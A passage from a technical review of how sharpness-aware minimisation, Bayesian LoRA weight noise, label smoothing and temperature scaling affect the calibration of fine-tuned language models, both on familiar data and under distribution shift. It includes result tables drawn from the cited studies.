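Sharpness and calibration error were positively correlated in the paper's experiments. But label smoothing removed 82% of the calibration error while curvature fell by only 8%, a drop within the variation between runs. A network can therefore be well calibrated without being much flatter, and SAM may work partly by lowering confidence in a way that has little to do with flatness. The focal-loss figure may be unreliable, since another comparison in the same paper gives an ECE of 0.083 for the same method, network and dataset.

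### SAM on language models

Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, fine-tuned T5 models with 77 million to 3 billion parameters. SAM raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, by 0.3 to 3.2 points across all four model sizes. The gains were often larger when training data were scarce. The researchers kept the extra training time to about 25% by using only a quarter of each batch to find the direction in which the loss rises fastest. These results concern task performance, not calibration.

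Newer work hasn't filled this gap. In *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) aim for accuracy with less computation. Their version of SAM selects a few layers at each step, so that only 21% of a large language model's parameters take part in the gradient calculation. Jukić and Šnajder compared JacHess with SAM on accuracy alone. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) does use flatness to improve calibration, but in models that match images with text.

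### Treating the fine-tuned weights as uncertain

A small training set leaves many weights poorly determined, yet ordinary fine-tuning settles on one value for each. Bayesian methods instead estimate a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior, and average the predictions of $N$ sets of weights drawn from it:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}p(y\mid x,W_n)$$

Suppose three draws of the weights give option A probabilities of 99%, 95% and 40%. The average is 78%. If all three had given 99%, the average would be 99%. Averaging therefore lowers confidence most where the draws disagree, which happens when the answer depends on poorly determined weights. The averaged prediction is never more confident than the draws are on average, so averaging suits an overconfident model but can make a calibrated one underconfident.

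Computing a posterior over billions of weights is impractical, so researchers restrict it to the small matrices that LoRA adds. The main methods differ in when they introduce weight noise.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) presents Laplace-LoRA. After ordinary fine-tuning, this method places a bell-shaped distribution around the final weights, with more spread where the loss is flatter. For a single weight, the variance is $1/(h+\lambda)$, where $h$ is the curvature of the training loss and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda=1$, a curvature of 99 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 3 gives 0.5.

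During fine-tuning, BLoB (2024) learns a mean and a variance for each weight in one of LoRA's two matrices, and draws those weights at random from the learned distributions at every training step. IVON-LoRA (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, 2025) does the same for both matrices. It replaces AdamW, the usual training algorithm, and derives the variances from a running estimate of curvature with almost no extra overhead.

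Training with random draws favours flat minima. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta+\varepsilon)]\approx L(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$. Noisy training thus penalises average curvature, while SAM looks for the worst nearby point.

### Results against plain fine-tuning

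Cong and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama 3.2 3B, using six sets of commonsense and science questions. The table gives averages over the six sets. "Mean weights" means the model was trained with noise but answers once, using the centre of the distribution, and "averaged" means it averages over ten draws from that distribution.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
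| Plain fine-tuning | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, averaged | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA, mean weights | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| IVON-LoRA, averaged | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |

Every method lowered ECE by far more than it raised accuracy, so answering more questions correctly can't be the main reason calibration improved, as it could be in the JacHess results. BLoB with averaging was the best calibrated but lost 1.1 points of accuracy. IVON-LoRA was the most accurate. *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) reported a 2.8% gain in accuracy and a 4.6% improvement in ECE over AdamW in an earlier test on Llama 2 7B.

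The large drops in log loss are weak evidence of better discrimination. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 7B, plain fine-tuning gave a log loss of 3.15 on the smaller version of Winogrande, where each question has two options. Assigning 50% to both options every time would have given 0.69. Laplace-LoRA reduced the loss to 0.60 and the ECE from 0.312 to 0.021, with 67.3% accuracy. A model with the same accuracy and 67.3% confidence in every answer would have a loss of 0.63. Laplace-LoRA almost eliminated the overconfidence, but its confidence scores still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

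Averaging can also make a model underconfident. In the *BLoB* experiments, Laplace-LoRA raised ECE on the ARC-Easy science questions from 0.121 to 0.333, with 80% accuracy. Overconfidence can contribute at most 0.20 to the ECE of a model that is right 80% of the time, so this model must have been underconfident on many answers. Yang and colleagues' own version lowered ECE on the same questions from 0.134 to 0.054, so the result depends heavily on the implementation.

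### Flatness or averaging?

Laplace-LoRA gives the clearest evidence that averaging improves calibration. It leaves the fine-tuned weights where they were, so the minimum is exactly as sharp as before, yet ECE fell by more than half. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a method that works on the same principle. The method takes a finished adapter and searches for the largest noise that keeps accuracy within a set tolerance, according to *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026).

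Comparing mean weights with averaged predictions from the same training run separates the effect of noisy training from the effect of averaging. In the *BLoB* experiments on Llama 2 7B, average ECE was 0.18 with plain fine-tuning, 0.12 with the mean weights and 0.05 with predictions averaged over ten weight draws. Noisy training therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement and averaging for the rest. In Cong and colleagues' results, noisy training accounts for about 60% of the improvement with either method.

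So something other than averaging also helps, but it may not be flatness. BLoB and IVON-LoRA also penalise weight distributions that are far from a prior centred on zero, which keeps the adapter's weights small and may shrink the logits. By default, IVON-LoRA also deletes the 10% of adapter weights with the highest variance, and Cong and colleagues found that deleting a small share of weights improves calibration by itself. To isolate the effect of flatness, a study would need to compare curvature and ECE while holding these other parts fixed.

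Tan and colleagues varied flatness and averaging independently, though again on images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without SAM, and either used one network or averaged five:

| Training | One network | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| SAM | 0.032 | 0.011 |

Averaging lowered ECE more than SAM did, and combining the two lowered it most. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points with SAM alone and 1.7 with averaging alone, which explains part of each reduction in ECE.

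Averaging helps only if the models disagree. In the *BLoB* experiments, averaging three separately fine-tuned adapters gave a mean ECE of 0.19, no better than a single adapter. Presumably all three were overconfident about the same answers. Weight noise also doesn't improve calibration on every task. In Tan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, a standard Bayesian method that learns a variance for each weight raised ECE from 0.040 to 0.103 and lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 76.3%.

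### Results from 2026

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, extended the approach to models with up to 30 billion parameters. They report best-case reductions of 84% in ECE and 76% in log loss, with training that takes about 1.2 times the resources of ordinary LoRA.

Samplawski and colleagues, who developed a competing Bayesian method, are more sceptical about the usual tests. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that plain fine-tuning with temperature scaling was about as well calibrated as BLoB on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They argue that models have little left to learn from such datasets. On ARC-Challenge, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the Bayesian method is mostly a computationally intensive way to correct confidence. Averaging over ten draws also takes ten passes through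 the model per answer.

The advantage of weight noise also depended on the amount of data. When Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on progressively larger versions of Winogrande, the Bayesian methods gave better calibration than plain fine-tuning on the small versions, but the difference disappeared as the training set grew. One would expect this if weight noise mainly corrects the overconfidence that comes from fitting a few examples too closely.

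## Does the improvement survive distribution shift?

The evidence so far suggests that only part of the improvement survives distribution shift. In the most direct test on a language model, label smoothing, mixup and a flat-minimum method all lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar questions, but most of the gain disappeared when the model had trained on a different set of questions. On images, methods that improve calibration under shift often work by lowering confidence everywhere, which can make calibration worse on familiar data. Stronger input smoothness hasn't reliably improved calibration under shift either.

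### What shift does to calibration

Models usually become overconfident on unfamiliar data because their accuracy falls without a drop in their confidence. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues as showing that calibration gets worse under distribution shift even where models keep some of their accuracy.

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the ARC-Easy science questions and tested it on CommonsenseQA. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% on ARC-Easy to 72.1% on CommonsenseQA, and its ECE rose from 0.065 to 0.254. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its mean confidence fell only from about 99% to 97.5%. The Wasserstein bound described earlier implies that smoothness can make confidence more stable under shift, but this model's confidence was already far too stable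 without any smoothing.

A higher ECE on new data can come from harder questions rather than unfamiliar ones. The same model had an ECE of 0.183 on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. A model that Xie and colleagues trained on ARC-Challenge itself had an ECE of 0.172 there, so most of the increase came from the difficulty of the questions.

Fine-tuning can also harm calibration more on shifted data than on familiar data. In *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Oh et al. (2023) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ImageNet photographs. Its ECE on ImageNet rose from 0.057 to 0.088. On five shifted datasets, which include sketches and unusual photographs of the same kinds of objects, its average ECE nearly tripled, from 0.074 to 0.219, while its accuracy barely changed.

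A model can lose its calibration even when the new data contain no new kinds of question. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to every answer on history and chemistry questions, and is right on 80% of the history questions and 60% of the chemistry questions. With equal numbers of each, 70% of its answers are right, so it is calibrated. If 90% of the new questions are about chemistry, 62% of its answers are right, so it is overconfident by 8 points.

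Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*, study models that combine several specialised subnetworks, called experts. A router sets how much weight each expert gets. They prove that when the router blends the experts' predictions, the blend can lose its calibration under distribution shift even if every expert is calibrated on the inputs it receives. If the router instead picks one expert per input, changing how often it picks each one does not harm calibration.

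However, their text experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism. They trained small models with four experts to detect toxic online comments. ECE was 0.071 on all comments and 0.108 on comments that mention a demographic group, but an ordinary classifier without experts did about the same (0.069 and 0.105). Accuracy was almost 5 points lower on the comments that mention a group, which could explain why ECE rose for both models.

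### Moving a confidence estimator to a new task

Separate estimators trained to predict how far a model can be trusted can fail badly on new tasks. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes one that predicts whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. Its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data but 0.81 on an external benchmark, where it was right only 13.8% of the time with its original decision threshold. Choosing a new threshold raised this to 86.8%, but reversing every original decision would have given 86.2%, so the estimator may have carried little useful information about the new task.

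Transfer between languages has gone better. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted estimators on mathematics problems in one group of languages, such as the Romance languages, and tested them on other languages. The proposed method had an average ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. However, a variant with a low ECE on familiar data did worse than raw token probabilities when it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another. The relationship it had learned between token probability and agreement among answers seems to vary between datasets.

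Calibration training can transfer between subjects. According to *CALIBER* (2026), training a model's confidence on mathematics problems also improved its calibration on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA and the trivia questions in TriviaQA.

### Smoothness methods on a language model

Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with label smoothing, mixup and CSAM, the variant of sharpness-aware minimisation described in the previous section. They tested the models on ARC-Challenge and on SciQ, another set of science questions, both after training on the same collection and after training on ARC-Easy. This makes it possible to change the training data while keeping the test task the same. The figures are ECEs:

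| Method | ARC-Challenge, trained on it | ARC-Challenge, trained on ARC-Easy | SciQ, trained on it | SciQ, trained on ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA, trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.172 | 0.183 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.254 |
| Label smoothing | 0.152 | 0.187 | 0.032 | 0.050 | 0.218 |
| Mixup | 0.105 | 0.179 | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.238 |
| CSAM | 0.132 | 0.208 | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.253 |

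When the training and test questions came from the same collection, all three methods lowered ECE. The CSAM result is rare evidence that searching for flat minima can improve calibration in a language model. But after training on ARC-Easy, CSAM was no better than plain fine-tuning on any other set, and clearly worse on ARC-Challenge. Mixup's advantage on ARC-Challenge shrank from 0.067 to 0.004.

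Label smoothing did best under shift, with a lower ECE than plain fine-tuning on SciQ and CommonsenseQA. But the SciQ result depends on the choice of bins. With adaptive bins, label smoothing had a higher ECE on SciQ than plain fine-tuning after training on ARC-Easy (0.077 compared with 0.066).

Lower accuracy explains some of this. On ARC-Challenge, the model trained on ARC-Easy with label smoothing was right 76.2% of the time, 3.6 points less than the plain model. The rest has to do with the size of the correction. If the models were overconfident throughout, label smoothing lowered mean confidence by 3 to 4 points on every test set, including ARC-Easy. That is a large correction for a model that is 6 points overconfident, but a small one if it is 25 points overconfident. CSAM lowered mean confidence by about a point on ARC-Easy but slightly raised it on the unfamiliar sets.

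Such severe overconfidence can be avoided. After training on ARC-Easy with Xie and colleagues' own method, which keeps predictions close to those of an early version of the model, the model had an ECE of 0.093 on ARC-Challenge and 0.125 on CommonsenseQA. They didn't test a Jacobian penalty or a Lipschitz bound, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of input smoothness.

The best weight-noise method depends on the size of the shift. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on elementary science questions (OpenBookQA) and compared their Bayesian-LoRA, which learns the noise during training, with a Laplace method that adds it afterwards. The Laplace method had the lowest ECE on OpenBookQA and on the similar ARC questions. Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest on computer science, law and health questions from MMLU, with ECEs of 0.111, 0.165 and 0.129. Lin and colleagues conclude that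 noise learned during training gives better calibration under large shifts. On engineering questions, however, Bayesian-LoRA had an ECE of 0.204, compared with 0.128 for the Laplace method.

### The cost on familiar data

A method that lowers confidence by the same amount everywhere can't calibrate a model on both familiar and shifted data. Suppose a model has 92% confidence in all its answers and is right on 90% of familiar questions and 70% of shifted ones. It is overconfident by 2 points on the familiar questions and 22 points on the shifted ones. Lowering its confidence to 82% leaves it 12 points overconfident on the shifted questions but makes it 8 points underconfident on the familiar ones.

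In the largest recent study of calibration under shift, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a different hospital scanner or photographs from a new location. Among models not corrected after training, those trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which penalises very certain predictions, were the best calibrated under shift. For networks trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of those it halved the ECE of standard training. Label smoothing and entropy regularisation were each less consistent when used alone.

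Methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on images like those in the training data. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off when they fine-tuned large pretrained models, although these models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. Once they recalibrated the models after training, no training loss was consistently better than the standard one.

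Other image experiments fit this explanation. Spectral normalisation raised ECE on clean ImageNet photographs and lowered it on corrupted ones. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) argues that mixup ensembles have low ECE on corrupted images because models become more overconfident as corruption increases, so encouraging underconfidence does no harm there. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed fine detail from some training images so that the model would rely less on it. This helped under shift but made the model underconfident on ordinary images, so they added a step that blocks training updates likely to worsen calibration on the original images.

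The trade-off doesn't always occur. When Oh and colleagues added label smoothing to one version of their CLIP fine-tuning, ECE fell on all five shifted datasets, from an average of 0.180 to 0.126, and on ImageNet, from 0.065 to 0.048. Accuracy hardly changed. The model had been overconfident on both kinds of data, so lowering its confidence improved calibration on both.

### Does a stronger smoothness constraint help?

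The most direct test of smoothness strength under shift comes from image models. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) compared methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network, including three that try to preserve distances between inputs. SNGP combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian-process output layer. DDU also uses spectral normalisation, but estimates uncertainty from how typical an input's internal features are of the training data. DUQ penalises the network when its slope differs from a target, and estimates uncertainty from the distance to the centre of each class.

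Postels and colleagues use "calibration" to mean how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, which this report calls discrimination. They couldn't use ECE because most of these methods don't produce probabilities. The table gives AUROC across all levels of shift for corrupted photographs (CIFAR), corrupted street scenes, and simulated driving in changing light and weather. Softmax entropy measures the uncertainty in an ordinary network's output probabilities, and dropout averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off.

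| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street scenes | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | Training failed | Training failed | Not tested |

Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only single-network method to beat softmax entropy consistently. This is true for the three sets of corrupted images, but on simulated driving SNGP was very slightly worse than softmax entropy. DDU was far worse than SNGP everywhere, even though both use the same smoothness constraint. The way a method turns features into uncertainty therefore seems to matter more than the constraint. This agrees with the ECE results on corrupted images, where SNGP's output layer produced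 nearly all the improvement.

Postels and colleagues then varied the strength of the regularisation in small networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. They correlated this strength with how well the networks' uncertainty ranked their answers. For DUQ the correlation was −0.83, so a stronger slope penalty tended to give worse rankings. Validation loss was lowest when DUQ's penalty weight was zero.

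The correlations for SNGP (0.58) and DDU (−0.30) are harder to interpret. Both methods set an upper limit on the singular values, so a lower limit means a stronger constraint, and it is unclear whether the correlations use the limit or the strength of the constraint. If they use the strength, tightening the constraint helped SNGP and hurt DDU. If they use the limit, the effects are reversed. The clearest benefit (0.76) came from MIR, which doesn't constrain smoothness and instead trains the network to keep enough information to reconstruct its input.

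Rotated digits are an odd test, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, and a network that confidently calls it a 9 is reasonable but counted as wrong. Still, Postels and colleagues' explanation for the weak effect of smoothness probably applies to language too. They suspect that pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images are. Embedding distance is also only a rough guide to difference in meaning.

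### Ensembles under shift

Averaging several models' predictions can avoid part of the trade-off, because it lowers confidence most where the models disagree, which should happen more often on unfamiliar inputs. In Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models on both familiar and shifted images. Temperature scaling each model before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted images than scaling the average, but often higher ECE on familiar images.

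*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers for satellite images under heavy simulated cloud. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed one model's ECE, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles reduced calibration error, but it remained large. A Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy, which is further evidence that this kind of layer can help without a smoothness constraint.

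These results may not carry over to fine-tuned language models. The members of an ensemble of these models can be too similar to each other for combining them to help, even on familiar questions, as with the three Llama 2 adapters in the previous section.

### Diverse features and the bound of Oh and colleagues

Oh and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to want diverse features rather than smooth ones. They bound a model's calibration error on new data by quantities that mostly depend on the training data:

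$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{train}}+\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}+\Delta+\text{sampling error}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared gap between the model's predictions and those of an ideal calibrated predictor, and $d$ is the number of features the model uses. $\Delta$ is the lowest total error that a single model of the same class could have on the two data sets. $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix after each feature is scaled to a variance of 1. It is 1 when the features are uncorrelated and close to 0 when one is almost a copy of another.

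Redundant features are risky, as a simple example shows. Suppose a review classifier has two features, one for praise of the acting and one for praise of the plot, with a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. A model that uses only the acting feature is hard to distinguish from one that uses only the plot feature on these data, because the average squared difference between their outputs is only 0.2. If the correlation were −1 in new data, the difference would be 4, or 20 times as large. If the features were uncorrelated in the training data, the difference would start at 2 and could at most double. These ratios, 20 and 2, equal $d/\sigma_{\min}$.

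The bound gives no useful numerical guarantee because it holds for any model, however badly calibrated. Predictions lie between 0 and 1, so $\varepsilon$ can't exceed 1. $\sigma_{\min}$ can't exceed 1 either, so $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least 1 even for a single feature. The comparison between redundant and diverse features is still useful.

The assumptions are also restrictive. The model must be a sum of separate functions of each feature, and every pair of features must be jointly normal. Each feature must also have the same distribution in the new data as in the training data, so only the relationships between features can change. A film-review classifier that receives reviews of kettles would violate this last assumption, since features for acting and plot would almost never be active.

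Smoothing doesn't necessarily make features more diverse. Dividing every feature by ten makes the network's representation ten times smoother but leaves the correlations between features, and therefore $\sigma_{\min}$, unchanged. A strong Jacobian penalty could even make features more redundant if it leads the network to ignore some differences between inputs.

In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of diversity depended on the data. On artificial data, a constraint that makes features less redundant lowered ECE under shift from 0.248 to 0.178. Self-distillation, which trains a model towards the predictions of another version of itself, did about as well (0.172). When they fine-tuned CLIP, however, the diversity constraint contributed little. These are its average ECEs over the five shifted collections:

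| Added to training | ECE under shift |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.184 |
| Diversity constraint | 0.180 |
| Self-distillation | 0.077 |
| Both | 0.079 |

Self-distillation gives each example its own soft label, so an ambiguous image can get a softer label than an easy one, whereas ordinary label smoothing softens every label equally. With the diversity constraint in place, label smoothing lowered the ECE only to 0.126.

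### What a direct test on language models would need

The existing experiments on language models don't show whether increasing smoothness improves calibration under distribution shift. Jukić and Šnajder tested JacHess on new domains but measured only task performance. Xie and colleagues measured calibration under shift but compared different methods rather than different amounts of smoothness. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same model on the same data several times, changing only the strength of a Jacobian penalty or Lipschitz limit, and measure accuracy, ECE and AUROC on both familiar and shifted questions.

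A study would also need to rule out the possibility that smoother models are better calibrated on shifted data only because their confidence is uniformly lower. Researchers could apply temperature scaling to every model using the familiar data, then test the models on the shifted data. If the smoother models were still better calibrated, the benefit would have to come from something other than a uniform drop in confidence.

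The answer format should also stay the same, because format can change calibration by itself. In the experiments on instruction-tuned models, adding a chat template alone raised the average ECE. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) keeps the format fixed in one experiment by training on one set of open-ended trivia questions and testing on another. In a second experiment, it trains on general instructions and tests on multiple-choice questions, so a change in ECE could come from the new subject matter, the new format or both.

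## How does smoothing compare with recalibration and calibration-aware training?

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence after training, usually matches or beats smoothing on familiar data and takes almost no computation. Label smoothing has had a clear advantage mainly where the test data were very different from the training data. Methods that train a model directly for calibration have done better than either in the few comparisons available, and some of them also improve discrimination.

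### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model gives two options logits of 2 and 0, its confidence in the first is 88% at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 2 halves the logits to 1 and 0, and the confidence falls to 73%. The leading option stays the same at any temperature, so accuracy doesn't change.

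Researchers usually choose $T$ by finding the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled questions the model didn't train on. If the model gave logits of 2 and 0 on every question and its top answer was right 73% of the time, the best $T$ would be 2.

With two options, temperature scaling keeps a model's answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change either. With more options, the order can change a little. For example, a model has 71% confidence on a question with logits of 2, 0, 0 and 0, and 69% on one with logits of 4, 3.2, −10 and −10. At a temperature of 2, these become 48% and 60%. Temperature scaling adds no information about which answers are right, and a single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another.

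### Free text and hidden logits

Temperature scaling suits multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one token. In free text, applying a new temperature while the model writes changes the answer itself. Researchers can instead rescale the token probabilities of a finished answer, but the effect then depends on the answer's length. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.9 and only one serious alternative. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 0.75. The probability of a one-token answer then falls by 15 percentage points, while that of a four-token answer falls by 34, from 0.66 to 0.32.

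Developers without access to logits can still recalibrate stated percentages, for example by reading every "95%" as 80%. But if a model states 100% on most questions, those answers all get the same corrected number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested a fix that needs neither logits nor labels, which is to move the answer into a user message.

### A temperature may not transfer

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) measured how much the best temperature changes under distribution shift. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, on three tasks and tested each model on a second dataset for the same task. For RoBERTa, the best temperature was 1.16 on the inference dataset SNLI and 1.25 on the more varied MNLI, so a temperature fitted on SNLI worked well on both. But the best temperature was 1.10 on the sentence-continuation task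 SWAG and 2.77 on HellaSwag, a version designed to be hard for models like these. Scaling with the SWAG temperature lowered the ECE on HellaSwag only from 0.119 to 0.112.

### Label smoothing against temperature scaling

Desai and Durrett also trained every model with label smoothing at a rate of 0.1, and applied temperature scaling to both versions. These are average ECEs over the two models and three tasks:

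| Training | Familiar data | Familiar data, scaled | Shifted data | Shifted data, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.074 |
| Label smoothing | 0.075 | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.048 |

On data similar to the training data, the ordinary models were already well calibrated, and smoothing tripled their calibration error. Under distribution shift, smoothing did better than temperature scaling on average, mostly because of HellaSwag, where it lowered RoBERTa's ECE from 0.119 to 0.021. On MNLI, temperature scaling did better for both models.

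Temperature scaling raised the ECE of the smoothed models on familiar data in all six cases, although a temperature below 1 should correct a model that is underconfident throughout. This would happen if the temperature was also fitted to smoothed labels. RoBERTa was right on 91.2% of SNLI questions after ordinary training. At that accuracy, the confidence that best fits the smoothed labels averages 82.5%, which is 8.7 points too low and matches the reported ECE of 0.087. So this experiment probably doesn't show whether smoothing and temperature scaling work well together on familiar data.

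A better test of the combination comes from Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, XLM-R and mBERT, on English examples, fitted the temperature on English too, and tested the models in other languages. XNLI is an inference task, and XCOPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The figures are average ECEs:

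| Task and model | Neither | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, XLM-R | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.049 |
| XNLI, mBERT | 0.123 | 0.063 | 0.104 | 0.067 |
| XCOPA, XLM-R | 0.201 | 0.160 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| XCOPA, mBERT | 0.235 | 0.200 | 0.124 | 0.068 |

The combination was best in three of the four cases, but its gain was usually smaller than the sum of the two separate gains. For XLM-R on XNLI, each method alone lowered the ECE by about 0.065, and together they lowered it by 0.084. Some overlap is expected because both methods reduce confidence. If a smoothing method only divided all the logits by the same number, temperature scaling would make it redundant.

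Experiments on other kinds of models have had similar results. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports that label smoothing and temperature scaling gave image classifiers similar calibration. In machine translation, though, smoothing also improved the translations, which temperature scaling couldn't do. Two results described earlier, Roschewitz and colleagues' on image classifiers and Samplawski and colleagues' on weight noise, also suggest that other methods often add little once a model has been recalibrated.

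There is less evidence comparing these methods on instruction-tuned models. Huang and colleagues reported the largest gains from label smoothing, but their main results don't include temperature scaling, so fitting a single temperature might have achieved similar gains.

### Fine-tuning for calibration

Xiao and colleagues did compare the two in the fine-tuning experiment on four preference-trained models described earlier. They also tested every method on ARC-Challenge, which the models hadn't trained on. The table shows averages across the four models. Answer-only fine-tuning trains the models on the correct letter. The regularised version also trains them on the question text and penalises calibration error.

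| Method | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 57.8% | 0.118 | 68.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.080 | 57.8% | 0.076 | 68.1% |
| Label smoothing | 0.150 | 60.4% | 0.086 | 65.8% |
| Answer-only fine-tuning | 0.045 | 60.0% | 0.042 | 72.8% |
| Regularised fine-tuning | 0.083 | 77.9% | 0.075 | 72.2% |

Answer-only fine-tuning had the lowest ECE on familiar questions for all four models, and the lowest or close to the lowest on ARC-Challenge. It also left the quality of the models' chat responses roughly unchanged. Label smoothing had three times the ECE of answer-only fine-tuning on familiar questions. This is surprising because, if the runs used the same data and settings, they differed only in that label smoothing used softer labels.

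Regularised fine-tuning sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and adds a penalty that pulls the model's confidence towards that accuracy. When the model was trained on the penalty alone, ECE fell almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing. Regularised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 20 points on familiar questions, but on ARC-Challenge the model was no more accurate than one fine-tuned only on answers.

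### Recalibrating without labels

Labelled questions can be expensive to obtain, for example in medicine. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a base model's probabilities instead of labels. Simply choosing the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's on unlabelled questions makes the tuned model underconfident.

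This happens because the models disagree on some questions. Suppose there are two options, and the tuned model gives A 90% while the base model gives it 40%. Raising the temperature lowers the 90% towards 50% but never below it, so the temperature that brings it closest to 40% is infinite. Luo and colleagues state this for any number of options, but with more than two the best temperature can be finite, for instance if the base model favours the tuned model's second choice. Their method, DACA, therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer.

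They tested it on MMLU, with a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects. These are ECEs averaged over subjects:

| Model | Uncorrected | DACA, no labels | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did about as well as temperature scaling with labels, partly because the labelled sets were small. The remaining calibration errors may also be smaller than measured, because MMLU has about 250 test questions per subject, few enough for chance alone to produce an ECE of several points.

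The base model doesn't have to be the one the tuned model was trained from. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B, the method lowered GPT-4o's ECE on a set of medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070. For open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues applied the method to P(True), and the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B on TruthfulQA fell from 0.310 to 0.052.

They also report that recalibrated confidence helps a system decide when to abstain, because accuracy rises among answers above any fixed threshold. Accuracy rises mostly because fewer answers now reach the threshold, and raising the threshold on the original confidence would have much the same effect.

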